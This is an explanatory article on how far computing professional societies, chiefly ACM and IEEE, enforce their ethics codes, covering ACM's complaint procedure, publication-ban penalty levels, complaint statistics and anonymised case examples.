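# Do professional societies in computing enforce their ethics rules?

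## What a professional body can take away

A professional society is a voluntary membership association for people who work in a field. The two very large ones in computing are the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). ACM dates from the beginning of the computer age and describes itself as the world's largest computing society. IEEE formed in 1963, when two American engineering institutes merged, and its members work in electric power, communications and biomedical engineering as well as computing. Artificial intelligence researchers also have their own societies, such as the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and large annual conferences, such as Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). Most of these bodies publish rules on ethical conduct, and most of the rules allow for punishment.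 Because nobody needs to belong to any of them to write software for a living, the effect of a punishment depends heavily on what each body can withhold.

People easily mistake the work of three other kinds of organisation for a professional society's. A scholarly publisher issues journals and conference proceedings, and its editors and reviewers decide what goes into them. A conference is a meeting, but in computing it also publishes papers, which a program committee of researchers chooses. The proceedings serve as the permanent record. A licensing board, such as a medical board, has the legal power to grant, suspend or withdraw permission to practise an occupation.

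ACM and IEEE are each a professional society, a publisher and a conference organiser. In its 2025 financial year, ACM had 37 special interest groups and sponsored 250 conferences and workshops with more than 75,000 attendees, according to the society's own figures in *New role* (2026) by Tom Crick, its Secretary/Treasurer since July 2026. ACM also publishes more than 75 research journals. IEEE publishes over 200 journals and magazines, sponsors more than 2,000 conferences and events, and adds over 200,000 conference papers a year to its digital library. Neither is a licensing board. A chapter on engineering ethics education by Brown, Long and colleagues sorts professional organisations into regulatory, body-of-knowledge, education and affinity organisations. Under that classification, ACM and IEEE have some features of the last three types and very few of a regulatory organisation.

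### Codes that inspire, educate and regulate

A code of ethics is a society's published statement of how its members, or everyone in the field, should behave. The usual classification, from *Professional codes* (Frankel, 1989), distinguishes aspirational, educational and regulatory codes. An aspirational code states ideals to strive towards. An educational code helps practitioners understand and interpret their duties, often with commentary and worked cases. A regulatory code sets rules that somebody can use to monitor conduct and impose discipline. Frankel placed the three on a continuum, as Buwert (2017) points out in *Examining the Professional Codes of Design Organisations*, and expected most codes to contain some of each.

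ACM's current Code of Ethics is a mixture of this sort. In the preamble, ACM (2018) offers the Code to "inspire and guide" computing professionals and also makes it a basis for remediation when somebody violates it. The wording leans heavily towards inspiration. In *ACM Code of Ethics* (*Communications of the ACM*, early 2018), the task force that drafted the Code explained that its third draft used "should" 76 times and "must" three times. It chose "should" because principles can conflict, and a person who "must" follow two conflicting principles breaks the Code whatever they do. This wording is sensible for advice, but it makes a violation harder to prove, since an accused member can answer that one principle had to give way to another.

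ACM and the IEEE Computer Society jointly adopted a second code, for software engineers, at the end of 1998. It does not provide for discipline. Don Gotterbarn, one of its drafters, wrote in *How the New Software Engineering Code of Ethics Affects You* (1999) that it emphasised education, guidance, support and inspiration, and contained no standards for stopping anyone from practising. He added that software engineers did not have to join any organisation, so there were "no realistic sanctions" for a breach.

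Judging societies by how often they punish members is open to a fair objection, because codes have other uses. Frankel listed eight functions of a code, including winning public trust, helping professionals resist improper demands from clients or employers, deterring misconduct and settling disputes. Of these, only deterrence and settling disputes depend much on anyone sitting in judgement. Buwert warns against dismissing a code for missing a goal it was never meant to meet, and that warning clearly applies to the software engineers' code. It applies much less where a society has written penalties into its rules and asks every member to accept them. Frankel also warned that a profession can pursue public trust as "a matter of strategy rather than morality", and a society that advertises a disciplinary code it never uses is open to that suspicion.

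Some evidence suggests that enforcing a code of ethics affects behaviour. Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) cites a meta-analysis in which having a code had no discernible effect on unethical conduct unless organisations had embedded it in their culture and actively enforced it. It also cites a study in which ACM's Code made little difference to the day-to-day decisions of software professionals and students. Because the meta-analysis found an effect only where culture and enforcement were combined, it doesn't show how much a society could achieve by punishment alone, from outside its members' workplaces.

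### Four things to lose

**Membership** is the first of four things a society can withdraw, and the only one it grants purely as a society. An expelled ACM member loses a premium subscription to the society's digital library, online books and courses, and a place in its professional network. IEEE members can vote, hold volunteer office, get conference discounts and rise through membership grades. The highest grade is Fellow, which the IEEE board confers each year on a small fraction of the voting membership.

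For a university researcher, the grade of Fellow may be the most painful loss. Colleagues and appointment committees recognise it as an honour, and because it is a grade of membership, it ends when membership does. Losing library access matters less, because most universities subscribe. An engineer at a company loses even less, since employers can also subscribe to IEEE's publications and few of them ask whether a programmer belongs to a society. The exception is an engineer whose job involves technical standards, because individual IEEE members vote in the working groups that write them. Mittelstadt writes that IEEE and ACM have no formal sanction beyond expulsion, and that expulsion does not affect the ability to practise. For most people in industry, this is accurate about membership, but it leaves out what the two organisations can do as publishers.

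Expulsion has limited reach because the societies' members are a small fraction of the world's software developers. Crick puts ACM's membership at 103,009, and IEEE (2025) announced in December 2025 that it had passed 500,000 members. Estimates of the number of developers vary by a factor of more than two, mostly because researchers disagree about who counts. *Developer Ecosystem*, from the programming tools company JetBrains, estimates that there were 20.8 million professional developers in 2025. *Global Developer Population* (2025), from the market research firm SlashData, estimates 48.4 million developers, including amateurs, based on the firm's own surveys, employment statistics and activity on programming sites. Bilic Arar (2025), in *There are 47 Million Developers in the World*, reports a SlashData estimate of 36.5 million professionals at the start of 2025.

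| Estimate of developers worldwide, 2025 | Number | ACM membership as a share | IEEE membership as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals, JetBrains | 20.8 million | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| Professionals, SlashData, as Bilic Arar reports | 36.5 million | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| All developers, SlashData | 48.4 million | 0.2% | 1.0% |

Even these shares are too high, because IEEE's total includes students and electrical engineers who write no software, ACM's includes teachers and students, and some people belong to both. On the lowest estimate of the workforce, the two societies together could expel at most about 3% of developers.

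**Access to publication** is a heavier loss, and people who never joined can lose it too. A publication ban stops a person, for a period, from submitting to, publishing in, reviewing for or helping to run a publisher's journals and conferences. ACM invites non-members to write, review and edit for it, so it can ban many people it could not expel.

The effect of a ban depends on computing's unusual use of conferences as its main place of publication. Electrical engineering, by contrast, had only four conference proceedings among its 50 top-ranked publications in 2019. *Learning to Drive on the Wrong Side of the Road* (2021), a history of how computing in the United States came to rely on conferences, describes a 1999 memo in which the Computing Research Association urged universities to consider more than journal articles when deciding on promotion and tenure. The debate over how to count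 conference papers continues in places. *Beyond Journals* (Tapolcai, Jelasity and Rónyai, 2026) mapped the conference papers of Hungarian computer scientists and recommended that national evaluators treat papers at the highest-ranked conferences as equal to articles in the top tenth of journals.

A ban from a major publisher therefore deprives a researcher of publications that universities look for when they hire and promote. The pressure to publish is especially strong in AI. In *Position*, a paper on the state of AI conferences, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025) calculated that output per faculty member had more than doubled in a decade to over 4.5 papers a year, and described intense pressure on doctoral students to publish in the top venues. A ban of several years could outlast a doctorate, and a student cannot wait it out as a tenured professor can. Banned researchers can still publish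 elsewhere, unless other publishers agree to honour the ban.

A publishing ban would hardly affect an engineer who ships products and writes no papers. Researchers at company laboratories fall between such engineers and academics. They often publish and may care a great deal about a ban, but their salaries do not depend on a tenure committee.

**Access to events and office** covers attending a conference, speaking at it, serving on its program committee, editing a journal, standing for election and receiving awards. A body may take these away without expelling the person or banning their papers. ACM has separate policies on ethics, harassment, awards and publications, so someone in trouble under one could in principle be in good standing under another.

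An academic excluded from events has fewer collaborators and a gap in the record of service to the field that promotion committees value. Exclusion can also indirectly prevent publication. Chen and colleagues note that most AI conferences require accepted authors to attend in person, so an excluded author may have to rely on a co-author or withdraw the paper. A company engineer loses some training and contacts, which can matter when looking for a new job but rarely threatens the current one.

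No computing society can take away someone's legal right to practise, the penalty that makes medical discipline serious. A doctor who loses a licence must stop treating patients, even if an employer wants to keep them. Software engineers in most countries do not need a licence, and neither do university researchers in computing.

Gotterbarn described how engineers could lose their livelihood under a society's code even without licensing. Some companies had written the software engineers' code into new employees' contracts, and early adopters of the code or its principles included the Royal Mail in the United Kingdom and a Siemens software centre in Bangalore. However, the employer, not the society, decides whether to act on such a clause. A society influences employers mainly through reputation, which requires someone outside the society to learn of the finding.

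### Questions to put to every body

Written rules make disciplinary systems look more alike than they are. Five questions bring out the differences.

1. **Whom do the rules bind?** A code that binds members stops at the edge of the membership, while a publisher's policy reaches everyone who submits a paper. The two are easy to confuse, because a society may address its code to a whole profession. ACM meant its Code for everyone who uses computing "in an impactful way", but only its members have agreed to abide by it.
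2. **Who may start a case?** The answer may be members only, any member of the public, or an editor or committee chair who notices something wrong. A plagiarised author has a motive to complain and usually the evidence to hand. People whom a faulty system has harmed may not know who built it, or that a society with a complaints form exists.
3. **Who decides?** Volunteers from the same field sit on most society committees, and they bring expertise along with friendships and rivalries. It also matters whether the people who investigate are the people who judge, and whether anyone hears an appeal.
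4. **What does the person lose?** The four losses above are the possible answers, together with lesser penalties such as a warning. Duration matters as well, and so does whether other bodies apply the same penalty.
5. **What does the public learn?** A body may publish the name, the offence and the penalty, or an annual count without names, or nothing.

The last answer limits what outsiders can know about the other four. Enforcement here means that a body has made a finding against a person, whom it has named or at least counted, and then imposed a penalty. An annual total of banned authors qualifies, even though it doesn't identify them. A formal warning, the mildest sanction, also qualifies if it follows a finding. A rule that permits expulsion does not qualify, and neither does an ethics reviewer's request that authors add a paragraph about risks, since that is advice about a paper.

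This standard will miss some real cases of enforcement. A committee that disciplines people in complete confidence leaves the same public record as one that never meets, and a member who resigns before a finding leaves nothing to count. If a body publishes neither names nor totals, people can conclude only that there is no public evidence of enforcement. The offence also needs to be recorded with the penalty, because twenty bans for plagiarism would show that a society polices its journals, but not whether it has ever disciplined a member for building a dangerous system.

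## ACM's Code of Ethics and its complaint procedure

ACM's governing body, the Council, adopted the society's first rules of professional conduct on 11 November 1966. ACM's archive of its codes holds four versions: the 1966 guidelines, the 1972 Code of Professional Conduct, and the 1992 and 2018 Codes of Ethics and Professional Conduct. Over those revisions, ACM moved from a code designed for discipline towards one designed mainly for guidance, though it kept the power to punish.

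### From discipline to guidance

The 1972 Code was the strictest. It contained general canons that an ACM member "shall" follow, professional ideals under each canon, and disciplinary rules under which members could lose their membership. Other professions had similar codes. *Using the New ACM Code of Ethics in Decision Making* (Anderson, Johnson and colleagues, 1993) explains that professional associations had traditionally used codes to establish their status, or to regulate members and so persuade the public that the profession could govern itself. Self-regulation required a way to deter misconduct, so associations usually combined a code with an ethics review board. Kremer's *Social, Ethical and Professional Issues*, a set of course notes on the 1993 article, adds that such codes tended to list possible violations and threaten sanctions.

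In 1992 ACM dropped that model. Until then the code's main function had been to monitor members' behaviour, according to *Making a Positive Impact*, a Communications of the ACM article that opened the next round of revision. ACM now emphasised teaching ethical principles and helping people apply them. The new Code had 24 imperatives written as personal commitments, and its first section opened with "As an ACM member I will". The preamble offered the Code as a basis for ethical decisions and only "secondarily" as a basis for judging a formal complaint. ACM made the change partly because the punitive model had created too many judicial problems, according to a survey of ethics codes by the research institute Data & Society, which cites the 1993 article by Anderson and colleagues.

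Gotterbarn, who chaired the task force for the 2018 Code, said in Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) that ACM had disciplined or expelled some members under the 1992 Code, but that "it didn't happen a lot." The article doesn't give the number of members or their offences.

The Council adopted the present Code on 22 June 2018. It makes the public good the paramount consideration, and its preamble refers to "remediation when violations occur", whereas the 1992 preamble referred to judging complaints. Gotterbarn told Xconomy that ACM now wanted a dialogue with individuals and companies, to help them think through decisions and repair any harm. As an example of a firmer response, he said ACM might not invite back an organisation that let an employee go on bullying people at a conference. That example concerns misconduct at an ACM event, where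 the society controls attendance. He gave no comparable example of what ACM might do about a harmful product.

A code that relies on guidance has to influence the people who read it. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They gave 11 short ethical scenarios to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and told one group to consider ACM's Code when answering. The instruction had no observed effect compared with a control group. Mittelstadt's remark that the Code made little difference to daily decisions is based on this study.

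A sample of 168 people could miss a small effect, and answering a written scenario has no consequences for the respondent, unlike refusing a manager's request. The experiment also tested only a single instruction to consider the Code, not years of teaching or the prospect of a complaint. Even so, it counts against the idea that showing developers the Code will change their choices.

### What the Code asks of people who build dangerous systems

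Principle 1.2 of the 2018 Code, "Avoid harm", defines harm as negative consequences, especially significant and unjust ones. Its examples include physical injury and damage to property, reputation or the environment. The principle permits some intentional harm, but people who build it into a system must make sure that it is ethically justified. The drafters explained in Communications of the ACM, when they presented their second draft, that they had cases such as self-defence and just war in mind. People who cause harm unintentionally must undo or reduce it as far as they can.

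The same principle obliges computing professionals to report signs that a system could cause harm. If their leaders then do nothing, they may have to blow the whistle. The first draft of the revision limited this duty to risks of serious personal or social harm. ACM removed that limit from the final text but kept a caution that capricious or misguided reporting can itself do harm, so professionals should first assess the situation carefully. Principle 1.7 lifts the duty of confidentiality when the information is evidence of a breach of the law, of an organisation's rules or of the Code, but only for disclosure to "appropriate authorities".

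Under principle 2.5, computing professionals should take "extraordinary care" to find and reduce risks in machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers must reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, "or it should not be deployed". Under principle 2.9, the best option may be not to implement a system when misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable. Under principle 3.7, leaders whose systems have become part of the infrastructure of society should keep monitoring how society uses them. Where no suitable standard of care exists, computing professionals have a duty to ensure that one is developed.

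On a strict reading, an ACM member who released an unpredictable system and never looked at its risks again would be in breach of principle 2.5, but a complaint would be difficult to prove. The Code does not specify how often "frequent" is, who should reassess the risks, or how large a risk must be. It also applies to individuals, while many people work on a large system. A complainant outside the company would have to identify an ACM member who made, or failed to challenge, a particular decision.

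ACM's booklet on the Code uses fictional examples to show how to apply it to software. In one, security companies and government organisations write a worm to destroy the services of a web host that shelters spammers and malware distributors. ACM finds the worm's purpose consistent with the Code because the services are clearly harmful, but asks its developers to take precautions for the host's innocent customers. In a similar real incident in 2008, an internet provider disconnected the hosting company McColo. The worm example shows readers how to weigh one principle against another, but ACM's analysis does not discuss whether anyone should face a complaint.

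### How a complaint proceeds

The *Bylaws of the Association for Computing Machinery* require members of ACM and its special interest groups, and anyone who receives an award from ACM or these groups, including nonmembers, to commit to the Code. The complaint procedure covers only suspected violations by members of ACM or its special interest groups, and only they have the procedural rights it grants to the accused.

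The steps described here are from the ACM procedure in force in 2022. ACM has since changed the appeal stage and perhaps other stages.

A complainant fills in a form, identifies the provisions of the Code at issue and describes the facts in as much detail as possible. The complaint must normally arrive within 180 days of the alleged violation. The chair of the ACM ethics committee alone decides whether to consider a later complaint. The chair may also open a case at any time without a complaint.

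This limit works well enough for an offence at a conference, which the victim notices at once, but badly for a faulty system, because the 180 days run from the violation and a design flaw may take years to injure anyone. ACM has chosen to look further back. The complaint described in *Upholding ACM's Principles* (Communications of the ACM, 2021) covered conduct around a 2017 conference and followed an investigation that began in 2020.

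**Initial review.** The chair has "sole discretion" to decide whether the complaint is within the scope of the procedure and whether ACM will pursue it. ACM ordinarily drops complaints that contain too few facts or that the chair has good reason to think were made in bad faith. Whatever the decision, the chair then notifies both sides in writing and sends the accused a copy of the complaint. Retaliation against a complainant is inconsistent with the Code, and a member who suffers it can file another complaint, but that does not help much if the retaliation comes from an employer.

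At any point the chair, in consultation with ACM's chief executive, may offer the accused remediation as a way to settle the matter. If the accused accepts, ACM tells the complainant and otherwise keeps the case confidential. These settlements require no formal finding, so outsiders cannot include them when counting how often ACM enforces the Code.

If the parties do not settle, the next stage is a preliminary inquiry, in which the chief executive may appoint staff or committee members to interview the parties and witnesses, read documents and consult experts who are also members. They send the chair a written recommendation. The chair then decides, again in consultation with the chief executive, whether the accused has violated the Code and what the penalty should be. ACM aims to finish this stage within six months. Up to this point, the chair and the chief executive control the screening,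 the investigation and the judgement.

An accused member who rejects the proposed penalty can have the Council hear the case. The chair may instead offer a panel of three randomly chosen Council members, whose decisions need two votes. The full Council hears cases in closed session at a regular meeting, with the Vice President presiding. The President attends without taking part, in case of an appeal. The chief executive and the accused may present witnesses and documents if they disclose them to each other at least 30 days beforehand.

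The Council votes by secret written ballot, first on whether the violation more likely than not occurred and shows a lack of integrity or other reasonable cause for action, and then on the penalty. Each decision needs three-fourths of all Council members, not merely of those present. The standard of proof is the ordinary one in civil lawsuits, but the required majority is larger than many legislatures need to amend a constitution. The 2018 Code booklet lists 17 people on the Council, so a decision by a Council of that size needs 13 votes from the 16 who remain after the President stands aside. Members with a conflict of interest must also withdraw, and the procedure counts personal knowledge of the conduct as a possible conflict. In a small research field, several members might have to withdraw, which would make 13 votes harder to get.

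In 2022, the accused had 30 days to appeal to ACM's President, who decided alone and aimed to do so within 60 days. That decision was final. An Appeals Committee now hears these appeals, as well as appeals over publishing offences and harassment. The deadlines are the same, but an appeal must now contain new material, or substantive information that might lead to a different decision. The committee's description also mentions a "decision subcommittee", which the 2022 procedure did not include, so the chair may no longer decide cases alone.

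The penalties in the 2022 procedure include a letter of admonishment, counselling, community service, temporary bars on attending conferences or volunteering, suspension, a ban on publishing in some or all ACM publications, and expulsion. ACM calls all of these "remediation", so that word in the Code's preamble can mean expulsion. SIGCHI, ACM's special interest group on human-computer interaction, mentions further penalties for breaking ACM's policies, including loss of an advanced membership grade and ineligibility for awards, and warns that some sanctions can last for life. All these penalties affect a person's standing in ACM. The 2022 list is not exhaustive, but ACM has no authority to make a company repair or withdraw a product.

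The complaint process is confidential throughout, but participants may consult a lawyer and talk to close family who promise to keep the matter private. A breach of confidence may count as a violation of the Code. When a case closes, ACM tells participants to destroy their documents, but it keeps the key records for seven years. It may tell its members the result of a Council vote.

### When ACM can decline a complaint

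Members must follow the Code in all their professional activities, including their work for an employer, but ACM does not promise to hear complaints about all of those activities. The chief executive and the chair of the ethics committee may decline any complaint. The procedure's two examples of suitable grounds are that another organisation has "a more substantial interest" in the conduct or dispute, and that the matter is already the subject of legal action or a government investigation.

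Together, these grounds cover most cases in which a computing system has done serious damage. If a medical device injures patients or a company leaks its customers' records, the employer has a larger interest than ACM in what its engineers did, the victims are likely to sue, and a regulator may investigate. ACM therefore has stronger grounds for leaving a case to somebody else when the harm is more serious.

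ACM has sensible reasons to hold back. It cannot compel witnesses or obtain a company's internal records, its judges are volunteers, and a finding against an engineer could affect an ongoing trial. But the clause is optional, so ACM may take the case anyway or postpone it until the employer, court or investigator has finished. If the case involves a possible crime, a complainant may ask ACM to resume once the authorities are done, even if they imposed no penalty. ACM could then use evidence gathered by a court or regulator, which would make up for much of what it cannot find out itself.

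People harmed by a system have little reason to pursue a case for that long. ACM acts only on violations of its policies and, on principle, does not redress harm to individuals. If a complaint succeeded, the engineer could lose their membership, but the victim would not get compensation or a repaired system.

### How many complaints ACM receives

In early 2023 a committee considering how much ACM should disclose about offenders published rough annual complaint figures in Communications of the ACM. The society had long argued over disclosure. Since 2018 ACM had received 5 to 10 complaints a year under the Code, of which 2 to 5 were within scope and had enough evidence to investigate. The ethics committee also handles complaints under the Policy Against Harassment, which ACM adopted in 2018. There were 10 to 15 of these a year, and 5 to 10 met the same criteria. A separate committee received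 about 100 complaints a year about publishing.

At the 2026 membership of 103,009, the Code figures mean roughly one complaint a year for every 10,000 to 20,000 members. The number of investigations from mid-2018 to early 2023 would be between 9 and 23. ACM dismisses a complaint without investigation if it is out of scope, is spurious, lacks enough information, or looks like an attempt to settle a personal disagreement. The committee did not report how many investigations ended in a finding or what the penalties were.

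The American Physical Society (APS) reports one total for complaints of every kind, from harassment to research integrity, so its figures can't be compared directly with ACM's count of Code complaints. APS's *2025 Ethics Report* records 33 complaints in 2025, up from 17 in 2024, and 26 dismissals. At most seven complaints therefore had another outcome, such as a sanction or an informal resolution, or were still in progress. APS received fewer harassment complaints in 2025 than the seven it received in 2024.

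APS attributes the overall increase to greater trust in the process and to new investigation procedures, which it introduced that year along with a redesigned ethics website. That is plausible, since people complain more when they know how to, but a rise in misconduct or in complaints without merit would also raise the count. The high number of dismissals fits a rise in complaints without merit at least as well as it fits greater trust. If APS is right, the number of complaints a society receives depends partly on how visibly it invites them, and ACM's low count under the Code is weak evidence that its members rarely break it. APS also reports its dismissals and outcomes annually, so outsiders can judge its system more easily than they can judge ACM's from the ranges ACM gives.

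There appears to be no public case in which ACM disciplined someone for a system they had built. The one Code case that ACM has described in detail ended in 2021, when the Council expelled a professor of computer engineering for corrupting peer review at several conferences. Communications of the ACM reported that ACM's policy generally prevents the ethics committee from commenting on its cases, and that the Council had made an exception in this case. ACM could therefore have investigated harmful systems privately. The unnamed members it expelled under the 1992 Code might also include someone who built such a system.

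## ACM's bans on authors and reviewers

ACM investigates many more people as a publisher than under its Code of Ethics, and its publishing rules also apply to people who never joined the society. Submitting an article makes the author and all co-authors subject to all of ACM's publishing policies, according to *ACM Publication Policies*, a page for authors at CHI 2027, a large conference on human-computer interaction. The same system also covers how reviewers, editors and conference organisers treat other people's papers.

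ACM's Publications Board, a group of volunteers, runs the system with help from the society's publishing staff. The Board's Ethics and Plagiarism Committee investigates complaints and decides the less serious ones. In the most serious cases, the committee makes a recommendation and the full Board decides in a confidential session. ACM's separate ethics committee takes part only in cases referred to it.

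ACM's system of bans began as a response to plagiarism. ACM had seen very few cases in its first 40 years as a publisher, according to *Plagiarism on the Rise* in Communications of the ACM, but it was uncovering several a year by the time the Board issued its first plagiarism policy in November 2005. For a substantially plagiarised article, ACM would take down the text, write to the author's department chair or supervisor, and require a letter of apology. Only repeat offenders could lose the right to publish with ACM.

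### Five levels of penalty

ACM's current penalties are much stricter. Under its *Penalties for Publication Violations* (2023), a first offence can lead to a ban, and the length depends mainly on how knowingly the offender acted.

| Level | When it applies | The paper | The person |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, incidental | A correctable mistake, or a clear lack of intent | Correction if published; revision or rejection if not | Official warning |
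| II, low | Harm that requires a retraction, even if it came from carelessness | Retraction or rejection | No ban |
| III, moderate | A reasonable person would have known the conduct was inappropriate | Retraction or rejection | One-year ban |
| IV, significant | Evidence of intentional or repeated misconduct | Retraction or rejection | Two-year ban |
| V, severe | Egregious misconduct, or repeated significant misconduct | Retraction or rejection | Five-year ban, referral to the ACM ethics committee and notice to the employer |

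A ban applies to every ACM journal, conference, magazine and book series. It also stops papers that ACM was reviewing or had already accepted when the ban began, so innocent co-authors can lose a publication. ACM enforces bans partly by checking names against a database of people under sanction.

ACM cannot force anyone to answer its questions, but refusing to cooperate with an investigation can raise the finding for a lesser violation to Level IV if there is some evidence that the violation was intentional. The committee may also combine several violations into one penalty, or punish them separately and run the bans one after another. In special circumstances it can depart from the scale, so a ban can exceed five years.

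It is unclear when ACM notifies employers about a case. Its penalty scale mentions notice to employers only at Level V. However, *ACM Publications Policy* (Mandryk, 2023), guidance for conferences on human-computer interaction, describes a letter to each author's dean, chair or supervisor as part of a Level III penalty. The Board's co-chairs then wrote in *FY'2024 Draft Annual Report of the Publications Board* (Hall and Srivastava, 2024) that ACM would "resume" such letters at Levels IV and V, which implies that it had stopped sending them. A dean who receives a letter can begin a separate investigation with its own penalties.

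ACM sends every Level V case, with the evidence, to its ethics committee. ACM may also refer lesser cases if the conduct might breach the Code as well. A member who plagiarises could therefore face expulsion as well as a ban. The Appeals Committee hears publishing cases on the same terms as Code cases. ACM (2025) lets the complainant appeal as well as the accused, so a plagiarised author whose complaint fails can ask for a second decision.

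### Nine years of complaints

ACM's *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* gives total publishing complaints for each fiscal year, which ends on 30 June. Each row covers the complaints received that year, even if the decision came later.

| Fiscal year | New complaints | Dismissed | Unresolved | Upheld | Not upheld | Average months to resolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 15 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 6.8 |
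| 2018 | 13 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2.3 |
| 2019 | 38 | 12 | 0 | 22 | 4 | 4.7 |
| 2020 | 43 | 19 | 0 | 16 | 8 | 4.8 |
| 2021 | 25 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 7.1 |
| 2022 | 58 | 17 | 2 | 23 | 16 | 10.7 |
| 2023 | 36 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8.4 |
| 2024 | 66 | 12 | 14 | 24 | 16 | 8.1 |
| 2025 | 82 | 6 | 71 | 2 | 3 | 8.3 |
| **Total** | **376** | **95** | **98** | **115** | **68** | **7.7** |

ACM dismissed 95 of the 376 complaints because they were out of scope or lacked evidence. It has investigated and resolved another 183, upholding 115 (63%). On average, it upholds about 13 complaints a year and publishes roughly 30,000 articles. Some of the 115 will have ended in no more than a warning, but ACM does not break the findings down by level. Even so, it has punished these violations and reported their number, which is more than it has published about the Code.

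The 2025 row cannot yet be compared with the others, because 71 of its 82 complaints (87%) were still open. Its two upheld complaints therefore don't show that enforcement has declined. The number upheld for 2024 also started low and rose as cases closed. In September 2024, Hall and Srivastava reported 63 complaints for that year, with 39 open and six upheld. ACM's later table has 66, with 14 open and 24 upheld. ACM does not appear to have published a row for fiscal 2026, which ended in June.

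The average of 7.7 months is too low for the same reason. It includes only finished cases, and quick cases finish first. The 2024 average rose from 4.6 months to 8.1 as slower cases closed. Scott Delman, ACM's director of publications, said in 2026 that cases can take a year or more, according to Retraction Watch's *Computer science society creates new research integrity role to address case backlog*. ACM was relying on a small group of volunteers and had decided to hire its first director of research integrity.

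Complaints have risen more than fivefold since 2017, but misconduct may not have risen as fast. Hall and Srivastava explain that editors and program committee chairs used to handle plagiarised submissions themselves by rejecting them without full review, but now report many of these cases to the committee. ACM upheld 74% of resolved complaints for 2017 to 2020 and 57% for 2021 to 2024. Allegations of stolen ideas may partly explain the drop, since Hall and Srivastava say the committee could not dismiss these immediately but could not support them in the end.

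These totals are also hard to reconcile with the figure of about 100 publishing complaints a year that Communications of the ACM printed in early 2023, since no year in ACM's table had reached 60 by then. The larger figure may include requests for advice that never became formal complaints.

Of the 82 complaints in 2025, 62 (76%) concerned authorship, including plagiarism. Another 14 concerned peer review, three concerned falsified research or other research misconduct, two concerned coercion, harassment or retaliation, and one concerned a conflict of interest. Most are still allegations. The mix probably reflects how easy each kind of misconduct is to detect as much as how often it happens. Anyone can compare a plagiarised paper with the original, and text-matching software catches many copies automatically. An invented experiment may leave no trace in the paper, so three complaints are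 weak evidence that falsification is rare.

The 14 complaints also may not show the full extent of organised cheating in peer review. By late 2024 the committee had heard informal reports of "rings" of reviewers who helped one another's papers, but had received only one official claim. Hall and Srivastava warned that some formal complaints of this kind might be too large for the committee to investigate, and that some alleged cheating extended to other organisations' conferences.

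### What offenders did and what they lost

ACM publishes short accounts of cases in which it found a violation, but leaves out names, dates and venues. ACM chose the examples, so they illustrate the penalties but don't show how often it imposes each one.

One of the mildest cases involved a journal author who suggested their former doctoral advisor as a reviewer. The two had not worked together for more than five years, and the author did not know that ACM treats an advisor as a conflict of interest for life. ACM acknowledged that its rule was stricter than those of comparable organisations and counted this in the author's favour. The journal still rejected the paper, and the author received a Level II penalty. The case shows that ACM will act on an honest mistake when it concerns ACM's own review process.

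In another case, several undergraduates wrote a conference paper with a professor and used generative AI tools to produce the list of citations, which they did not check. Mandryk had warned in 2023 that chatbots invent plausible references, and that ACM could treat these as falsified content. The conference rejected the paper without full review, and ACM banned the professor for one year for failing to supervise the work. ACM's account mentions no penalty for the students. Under ACM's authorship policy, every author is fully responsible for a paper's content, but according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, ACM can give co-authors different penalties depending on what each of them did. The one-year ban matches Level III, which applies when a reasonable person would have known better. Nobody had yet relied on the false citations, because the paper was never published.

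ACM banned a graduate student for two years for misusing a paper the student had reviewed. After reviewing another group's conference paper, the student ran experiments with similar techniques and published the results without citing that group or telling their own co-authors where the idea came from. ACM retracted the student's paper but did not penalize the co-authors further. Theft of an idea is usually hard to prove because the wording differs, but the student's role as a reviewer would have helped to show how they knew about the earlier work.

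ACM imposed its heaviest penalty over a citation scheme involving conference organisers. The organisers of several conferences had altered the reference lists of papers to add citations to their own work, and at least some of the papers' authors did not know. Several collaborators had also padded papers with large numbers of irrelevant citations to themselves. The scheme affected more than 100 papers over several years. ACM banned the main offender for 25 years, close to a lifetime ban for an established academic, and another for 10. Others had papers retracted and received bans of one or two years. ACM does not explain how it arrived at 25 years, which is five times the Level V term, but the rules on consecutive bans and special circumstances would both allow it.

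Findings like these should lead to retractions, because Level II and above require ACM to retract any published paper directly involved. Few such retractions are public. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, found 354 ACM retractions since 1997 in Retraction Watch's database, the most comprehensive public catalogue of retractions. Of these, 348 (98.3%) cited compromised peer review, and almost all came from two conference proceedings that ACM retracted in 2021. None cited plagiarism or misconduct. Yet ACM's own examples include a paper it retracted because an advisor had published a former student's thesis work without naming the student as an author.

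Some of the gap is easy to explain. ACM catches many offences before publication, when it only has to reject the paper, and a Level I finding needs only a correction. Some notices may never have reached the database. ACM also keeps a private "dark archive" of works removed from its digital library, which outsiders can't check. Oppenlaender thinks the main cause is that ACM sets what it calls an "extremely high" threshold for retraction, and so leaves in place papers that other publishers would retract. Oppenlaender accepts that the database can't be used to confirm this. If Oppenlaender is right, ACM sometimes punishes an author while readers continue to rely on the paper.

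### Harmful systems and people who do not publish

Nearly all of ACM's publishing rules concern how people write, credit and judge papers. If a team published an accurate, properly credited paper about software that screens welfare claims, and the software then wrongly cut off thousands of people, none of the offences on ACM's penalty scale would fit what the team did. Retracting the paper would also leave the software running.

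The rules on research with human participants come closest to covering harm of this kind. ACM (2021) requires authors to minimise potential harm to the people they study, justify any remaining risk by its benefits, protect privacy and obtain informed consent. ACM can penalise a breach at Level II to Level V and may attach a note of concern to the paper. These rules would apply to a team that tested the welfare software on claimants without their consent and reported the test in an ACM paper. They would not help claimants whom the finished product harmed later, who would have to complain under the Code, which works only if somebody responsible belongs to ACM.

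A developer who invented safety test results for an ACM paper would have falsified research, and ACM could impose a long ban whether or not anyone had been hurt. ACM could not act on the same invented results if they appeared on a company's website, because it investigates only its own publications. Five of the complaints it received in 2025 concerned non-ACM publications.

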